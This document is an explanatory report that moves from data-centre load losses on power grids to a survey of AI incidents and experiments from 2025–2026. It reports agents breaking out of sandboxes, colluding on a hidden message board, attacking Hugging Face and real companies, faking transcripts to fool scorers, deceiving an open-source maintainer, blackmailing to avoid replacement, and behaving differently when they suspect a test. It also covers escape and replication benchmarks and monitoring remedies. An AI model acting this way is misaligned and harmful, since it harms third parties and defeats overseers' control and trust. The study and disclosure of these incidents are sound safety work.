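Past events are a weak guide to larger ones, partly because the grid's condition changes from hour to hour. The following approximation gives the initial speed at which frequency rises after a load loss:

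Rate of rise = (ΔP × f) / (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is the lost load, f is the normal frequency of 60 Hz, and S is the total rated capacity of the spinning generators. H measures their inertia as the number of seconds their stored energy could supply that capacity. With 30 GW of generators and an H of 4 seconds, losing 2 GW of load raises the frequency by 0.5 Hz per second, and halving H doubles that rate. Mughees and colleagues simulated this case in detail and got 0.46 Hz per second over the first tenth of a second, but they did not fit their model to the Virginia events.

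The July 2026 loss happened when PJM was serving nearly 100 GW, so many generators were running. On a mild night, with fewer generators running, the same loss would push the frequency up faster. Some power stations might already be at their minimum output and unable to go lower.

Larger losses can set off effects that smaller ones do not. In 2024, voltage rose to 107% of normal, and NERC's review describes no second wave of losses from high voltage. In 2026, high voltage added more than 1,000 MW to the loss, which an engineer scaling up the 2024 event could have missed. A still larger loss is physically possible in the same area. Dominion's two biggest data-centre clusters have peaked separately at about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, and the 2026 loss was about 60% of that combined total.

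Data centres can also endanger the grid when they reconnect, though past events provide little evidence about this risk. If thousands of megawatts of load return at once, demand can exceed generation and lower the grid's frequency. NERC found no significant problem when the load returned in 2024, but warned that an uncontrolled return could cause one in future.

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, estimates that the grid can suddenly lose at most 3,200 MW of load and keep a stable frequency. Virginia lost more than that in July 2026. ERCOT has identified four groups of large loads that could each exceed this limit if a single disturbance disconnected them while they were using all the power ERCOT has approved for them. Each group currently uses less than 3,200 MW. ERCOT has already reduced the power it allows on some transmission routes in case a sudden load loss overloads them,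 so some power stations must produce less even when there is no disturbance.

ERCOT's records lack much of the data it would need to predict such an event. Owners of large loads are not registered participants in its market, so it has limited power to demand data from them after a fault. When Gravois described the 24 events at cryptocurrency mines, ERCOT had identified none at large conventional data centres in Texas. He could not say whether those data centres had stayed connected through every fault or had disconnected without ERCOT noticing.

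## Recorded cases of AI systems leaving their intended bounds

The load losses in Virginia didn't depend on a choice by an AI system. In other incidents since 2025, an AI agent itself took the harmful step, usually while its developer was training or testing it. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, so incidents they missed or didn't disclose are absent from the record.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

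ROME, a programming agent, is the most direct recorded case of an AI system taking computing power. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained it on Alibaba's cloud servers using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. The team's paper *Let It Flow*, published on 31 December 2025, reports that ROME diverted GPUs meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

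Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers used to train the AI model ROME. Some traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network. The training team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. When the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the actions that caused it. ROME had also opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud.

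The match between two separate sets of records is fairly strong evidence that ROME's actions caused the traffic. According to the team, no prompt included instructions for mining or for the outside connection, and the tasks required neither. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the team to legal trouble. The team's account does not include the number of GPUs, the hours or the money involved.

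It is much less clear why ROME did this. The team calls the episodes "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but presents no reasoning in which ROME planned to use the money for another aim. ROME may have been repeating something it had learned from text about mining, or trying out actions that training had not yet discouraged. A malicious program hidden in one of the tasks could also be responsible, since the team built many of them from public software. Publishing the logs would help settle this, as would repeating the training with different rewards to see whether the mining changed.

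The team does not identify any flaw that ROME needed to exploit, so nothing may have blocked its outgoing connections before the firewall reported them. An electricity meter would probably have shown nothing unusual, because a GPU can draw about as much power mining cryptocurrency as training a model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous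 cyber work.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal service, and the agents discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. Some then found a previously unknown flaw in the service and used it to reach the internet.

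*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

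These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few agents assigned work to hundreds of others. Some hurt their own chances of passing the test by running experiments that might help the rest.

The attack began with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July the agents started running commands on the company's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several of its computer clusters. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the company never adopted it. The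 agents did much of this from a computer that an outside customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they already had a way to produce the answers. But they had also read the research paper about the test, and they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag.

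The agents broke into Hugging Face to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Some also looked for a way to use Hugging Face's systems to replace their target programs with easier ones, but stopped when they found no connection between those systems and the targets.

The evidence for this motive is good, though it comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. The messages on the board also support it, since agents spent days on methods of deceiving the scorer before the attack began. They took credentials, computing access and private data because these might help them pass a test. This is roughly what Omohundro's theory predicts, though on a limited scale and for an ordinary goal. None of the evidence suggests that the agents wanted to stay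 outside OpenAI's systems or to gain power for its own sake.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's records contain signs of trouble from two months earlier:

- On 8 May, an agent whose training task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to get through the software service to the internet. Another left a note there on 12 May asking for a missing file.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
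- On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the service as a message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. Investigators found that agents had taken control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and let cyber tests resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

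OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. But on 27 June the staff on call already knew which test was responsible and how its agents were communicating. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the board, which suggests that the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until 20 July, when its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) highlights the week between the lockout and this discovery.

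An alarm about its own systems led OpenAI to the answer. On 19 July, agents gained administrative control of a computer cluster in its research environment. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this as a "significant loss of control" in which escaped agents took over a big part of OpenAI's computing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's report describes a narrower event and does not give the share of its computing that the agents controlled. Russell also said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face came back to take over OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI attributes part of the takeover to a different model, whose agents found keys that earlier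 agents had left behind.

OpenAI began removing the agents' access within a day of the alarm, so people could still stop them. But nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the attack in the 12 days before that, because nobody there knew about it.

### What six days on site could establish

Wijk and colleagues originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also shared about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The investigators estimate that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

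OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published findings. The agreed scope left out the warnings in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The inquiry therefore provides no independent check on why OpenAI missed the attack. The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had locked it away.

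Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say the agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint in whatever transcript they were reading. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

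Agents could also tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of commands, which agents had produced while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious. More skilful tampering would have been harder to see, but the investigators would have expected to find some intermediate attempts if it had occurred.

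The strongest findings, such as the size of the board and the number of agents in the attack, come from messages the investigators could count or trace to particular agents. Claims about what typical agents were thinking depend more on the AI summaries. OpenAI's report agrees with the inquiry on the main events, but both rely on OpenAI's data.

### Tests left connected to the internet

After OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding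 between the two companies.

In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model failed to reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke in. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. In every run, the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but this never led it to stop.

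Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry because it expected a fictional company to install it. It needed an email account to publish the package, and it tried and failed to get money for a phone number to register one. It then found an email provider that didn't require a number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

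In the third incident, an unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real company if it could, because many runs gave the model no reason to look outside. A proper rate would include only the runs in which it came across a real system. Anthropic also assessed its own models, though it promised to publish one transcript and was discussing an independent review with METR.

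In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collects reports of similar incidents at other developers. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during Irregular's tests. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public site in the others. Google said the model did no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the incidents since July but did not consider them worth announcing until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

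Meta's Muse Spark model also attacked a real company after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the model changed the company's internal systems, but Meta has not said what the model changed. OpenAI reported another case at Irregular in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explain that, in a separate British test, the testers gave the agents internet access on purpose.

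A breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, apparently happened during training. Willison quotes an October report from the Australian parliament in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if its models reach the internet improperly. It is unclear from this remark whether the agents exploited a flaw or used an open connection, or whether they obtained anyone's medical information.

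It often took months for such incidents to come to light:

| Case | Activity began in 2026 | Came to light | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | April | 24 July | Anthropic, in old records |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | May | July, public in September | not disclosed |
| OpenAI's agents on public wikis | 11 May | September | outside researchers |
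| OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia sites | 12 May | October | Wikimedia Foundation |

OpenAI's agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on the public wikis about a web research task. They edited test pages on sites run by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and sent those sites hundreds of thousands of data queries. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and its review was still going on. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves. Other developers could well have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

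### Misconfiguration or misaligned behaviour

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning that the faults lay mostly in the test set-up rather than in a model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers don't want.

The prompt is the best evidence for Anthropic's view. Each model had instructions to break into something and an assurance that it could not reach anything on the internet, so a model that trusted the prompt had good reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Four competing developers also had incidents in the same contractor's tests, which suggests a common fault in the set-up. Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own.

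OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to misaligned behaviour, and the evidence for that is stronger in this case. The agents' instructions limited them to the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined it because it might help the other agents. The agents also had to exploit a flaw to get out, while the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that people had left open.

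Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the model probed its surroundings beyond the permitted limits more often as training went on. Some of these attempts earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

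Even so, the set-up affected how the models behaved. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but the incidents on the wikis and the notices to over 100 organisations make it hard to accept that this was rare. OpenAI later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and developers will continue to train and test models without those protections.

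Willison suggested in August that the models lacked restraints because developers add safe behaviour late in training, though he said he knew little about how such training works in practice. His explanation may fit the research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it would continue after recognising that the company was real. Gemini and Anthropic's unreleased model stopped at that point, so misconfiguration explains most of what they did. It is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs, and for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Mythos 5 falls in between, since it considered whether the company was real but reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but cautions that three isolated incidents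 are not a controlled comparison.

### Cases since October 2026

In October the *New York Times*, quoted by Willison, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

A more serious case began on 20 October, when about 40 agents started searching Epoch AI's website for administrators' credentials and the private records of FrontierMath, its mathematics test. The research company Trajectory Labs had told them to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the incident, says that Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch AI recorded 487 messages, 36,411 requests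 to a decoy and more than 200 attempts to open the test records. Some agents posed as staff.

The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy, found the real server and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other routes. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI could not confirm this. The instructions pushed the agents so hard that the case is weak evidence of what they would do in normal work, but it shows that moving an agent to a copy of a website achieves little if the agent can still reach the original.

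On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a milder incident from a few weeks earlier. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Nobody lost any data, and the agent did not leave its containment.

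### Whether any system kept running elsewhere

None of these accounts describes a model copying itself to outside hardware and continuing to run there. Anthropic states that Claude did not do so in any of its three incidents. ROME mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs its developers had given it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes stolen credentials, data and code, but no copying of model weights.

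The agents left programs running on other companies' machines. At Hugging Face, a small program checked for new instructions every five seconds, and the agents controlled it from OpenAI's servers. The agents depended on OpenAI's chips and electricity throughout. When Hugging Face withdrew their access, some of them noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but could not identify it.

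The agents' messages and tools outlasted the agents. The keys that helped a different model take over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July had been in the shared service for days. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that such messages have the elements of a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next. An agent reads an instruction that changes its behaviour, then passes the instruction on to other agents through email or shared documents. Each agent would run on its owner's hardware, so the worm could spread without copying any model's weights or renting servers.

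## Experiments on whether models leave their bounds, copy themselves or take resources

In an experiment, researchers can count how many AI agents had a chance to leave their bounds and ignored it, which incident records don't show. They can also test separately whether a model can escape or copy itself and whether it will do so when nobody asks, two questions that are mixed together in an incident.

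### Escape and copying on request

Researchers measure models' ability to escape a sandbox by telling them to break out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios. The agent works in a container, a fairly light kind of sandbox, which runs inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine imitates a separate computer and has stronger barriers, so an agent that gets out of the container is still confined. In March 2026 AISI reported that models often got out when the sandbox had a configuration mistake.

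Such mistakes also occur in practice. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found several mistakes that models had used, though none led to a breach of an outside system. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox itself to reach outside resources.

Copying a model onto new hardware takes more steps. In 2025 Black and colleagues published RepliBench, which divides replication into four stages and tests them with 20 kinds of task. The best of the five models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. Models could already rent servers and copy out weakly protected weights, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running. AISI later reported that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023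 to over 60% in 2025.

A model that does well on each stage separately may still fail at the whole task. If the stages were independent, an agent that completed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only about 13% of the time. People would probably also try to stop a real attempt.

Other researchers have tested self-replication from start to finish. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. In 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* added hacking to the test. These results make it hard to argue that today's models can't replicate, but they don't show that a leading company's largest model could get its own weights past the company's defences or pay for the servers to run them.

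There is much less evidence about whether models would copy themselves unasked. In a 2025 test, Anthropic led Claude Opus 4 to believe that someone had already copied it to an outside machine. The model then made backups and wrote down its "ethical decisions" unprompted, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. The test shows how the model behaved when it was led to believe it was already outside, but it doesn't show whether the model would have copied itself there.

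### How Siren tempts an agent

Siren, a test that Anthropic's Oscar O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani published on 24 November 2026, measures models' willingness to escape by making escape easy. They built 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes from five common tools, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Each sandbox has a wrong setting or a known flaw that is easy to find, so a model that stays inside probably had the skill to escape.

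The agent receives a routine maintenance task, which is sometimes impossible to finish inside the sandbox. The bait is something outside the sandbox that would help, such as an important file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions also tempt the agent to leave, for example by urging it to search everywhere or stressing that the job is urgent, but they never give it permission. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Claude itself wrote and tested these texts, and that AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or allowed the agent to go outside. The variations produce more than 1,700 scenarios, all run inside a second sandbox with no internet connection.

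Anthropic recorded whether the model looked outside the sandbox or tried to leave it, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. It calls the last misaligned use. In a typical case, an agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it after concluding that its task permits this.

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to its products. The four most recent, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside their bounds in 21–32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6–1.6%. Mythos 5.1 misused what it found in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. In a set of 1,700 scenarios, that is 10 to 27 cases for each of the four recent models and about 440 for Mythos 5.

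The wording of the instructions affected how often models went outside the sandbox. Anthropic repeated the test after removing deadlines and costs, then the phrases about searching and permissions, and finally all the tempting text. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases telling the agent to search more widely may have led models to go outside. Some of the agents that looked outside were therefore probably following an instruction too zealously. That excuse is weaker for misaligned use, which by definition excludes any action the instructions could reasonably be read to allow.

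Anthropic can only partly explain why the newer models did better. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports that the company had added examples of good behaviour to its training data and suitable scenarios to its reinforcement learning. But Infobae notes that Anthropic doesn't consider this training enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result. Clubic adds that this model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's research model seems to have learned to probe its limits through the same general method, so the outcome probably depends on which actions the training tasks reward.

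### What kept agents inside

Anthropic then tried three remedies. The simplest was to describe the sandbox in the agent's instructions and add six rules. The rules prohibit, among other things, reading the host machine's files, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to off-limits destinations. An agent that needs access it doesn't have must stop and tell somebody.

With the rules, models reached outside 68–96% less often. The rate for the recent models fell to about 2% or less, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, its rate without them must have been roughly three-quarters or more.

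The size of this effect suggests that many agents went outside their limits because nobody had told them clearly what the limits were. An operator can easily fix that by stating the limits, but this may not be reliable, because Mythos 5 had the same rules and often ignored them.

The second remedy gave agents a way to report a flaw to the people in charge of the sandbox. This lowered the share of scenarios in which they reached outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic also added a tool that shows whether another model has already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios.

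Anthropic's third remedy was a filter from Claude Code, in which a separate model checks each action against the user's request. When Anthropic replayed the episodes of misuse, the filter blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96–100% of them. This figure is probably too high, because Anthropic had tuned the filter on the same episodes. The test also covered only commands typed into a command line, and some of Claude Code's other tools, including its file readers, bypass the filter.

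With all three remedies, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Zero cases in 1,700 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 570. The scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is larger. The remedies also led two of the models to complete about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that were possible inside the sandbox. Anthropic says that owners must still configure and repair their sandboxes properly.

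### Why these rates do not apply to ordinary use

Every Siren scenario has an easy way out, something useful on the other side and, in the standard version, a text that tempts the agent to look for it. Most ordinary tasks have none of these. Estimating a real-world rate would require multiplying Siren's result by the share of tasks in which such a situation arises, and nobody has published that share. If, to use invented numbers, it were one in 10,000 and the model misused what it found 1% of the time, there would be one misuse per million tasks, or ten a day for a company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day. A model with a low rate can therefore still cause regular incidents if enough people use it.

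Comparisons between models can also mislead, as Anthropic notes about its audits, in which it searches for scenarios that make a model fail. Researchers often adjust the details to suit the model they are testing, so another model may fail less often only because nobody has found the version that works on it. Siren uses one fixed set of scenarios for all six models, which makes its comparisons fairer. But all six are Anthropic's, and Claude wrote the temptations. Models from other companies might respond to different ones.

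### Agents with a live internet connection

AISI probably came closest to a test under real conditions, though unintentionally. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents practise attacks, using 122 runs with seven models. The developers' filters against dangerous cyber work were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the runs.

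Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in 44 runs. These percentages are uncertain because the runs influenced each other. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

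That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when an agent sent data through the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

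AISI had given the agents internet access, so none of this was an escape from a sandbox. The case for calling it unsanctioned rests on the task prompt, which, according to OpenAI, listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI concedes that it had not specifically told the agents to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within its intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, does not settle how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

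### A simulated attack through trusted software

The attempt on the open-source project was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI has also tested models for such attacks in a full simulation. In September 2026 it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

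OpenAI, by contrast, states that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Astra's flagged actions included using a service's credential to read workplace messages and changing a script to get round a safeguard. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it searched for credentials more often than Sol.

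Both results could be right, since OpenAI's tasks were mostly everyday programming work, while AISI's agents were in a cyber exercise without filters. Skill may also explain part of the gap in AISI's test. If the test counts only completed attacks, a weaker model that tried just as often would have a lower rate. Siren avoids this problem by using flaws that are easy to exploit and recording attempts as well as successes. The distinction between willingness and skill may not matter much to an operator, however, because an agent that is both willing and able is more dangerous than one that tries and fails.

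### Rerunning real incidents with different evidence

Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up for most of what happened when its models attacked real companies. It has since found a fourth such incident, and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, altered what it had seen and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, not simulated, it acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

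Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model acted against the company in the reruns.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
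| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but an explicit prohibition made a large one, which agrees with Siren's result on stated rules. Because the researchers changed one thing at a time, the results are fairly strong evidence about the cause. However, the model was continuing an attack already in its record, so the figures don't show how often it would start one.

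The reruns also weaken the most reassuring part of the original incidents, which was that Anthropic's unreleased model stopped once it identified its target as real. That was mostly luck, since the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time when restarted from the same point. Mythos 5.1 did so about 14% of the time, and most other models never did.

Anthropic also built new exercises on a simulated internet that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

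### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it treats its actions as monitored, or worse because it treats them as harmless. Researchers have evidence for both, so they can't assume that tests understate the danger.

In 84% of runs in the 2025 tests, Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's private information to avoid being replaced. Anthropic later withheld the full results of similar scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by Willison, the model often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic assumed that it also recognised this when it didn't say so. Good behaviour in those scenarios would therefore have shown little about how the model would act in a real emergency.

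In Siren, the four recent models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43–67% of scenarios, while the two older ones did so in 29% and 36%. The models that suspected a test more often also misbehaved less, and Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion made them careful or training produced both traits.

Sonnet 5.5 mentioned a test in 67% of scenarios, and its misuse rate was at most 1.6%. Even if all of its misuse happened in the other 33%, the rate there would be at most about 5%, far below Mythos 5's overall 25.8%. Written suspicion of being tested therefore can't account for all of the improvement, unless the scenarios that prompted it were also the ones most likely to lead to misuse. Suspicion that the model didn't write down could account for more.

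O'Rahilly says other experiments at Anthropic suggest the opposite, that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real. The simulated exercises fit this, since the newer models attacked only after concluding that nothing was at stake. Mythos 5 fits less well, because more realistic evidence barely changed its actions. If O'Rahilly is right, some tests overstate the danger. But the effect doesn't protect anyone if a model persuades itself that a real network is simulated.

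More convincing tests would help, but they are difficult to build. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still named the organisation, identified one of its operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. It is probably better to change the evidence within a single scenario, as Anthropic did in its reruns, because researchers can then measure the effect of the model's belief without hiding the test completely.

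### Computing power, money and electricity

Few controlled experiments test whether agents gather computing power, money or energy without being asked. Siren comes fairly close to testing this, because its bait is something useful that the agent has no right to take. But the bait helps with the assigned task, and a model that takes a credential to finish a job may not take a second one that the job doesn't require.

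The reruns and reviews of real incidents provide some indirect evidence. When Mythos 5 looked for money to get an email account, it tried cryptocurrency and credentials for online payment services, but only as a step in its task. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in the fourth incident either. This fits a modest version of the theory of instrumental goals but does not support the idea that agents accumulate resources for later.

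One of Astra's flagged actions in OpenAI's simulation is harder to classify. The agent enabled every available action, switched off the approval step for each, and then scheduled an automated job. It may have done this to get more freedom than the job needed, or because it was the quickest way through a settings page. Determining which would require a comparison, not just the flag.

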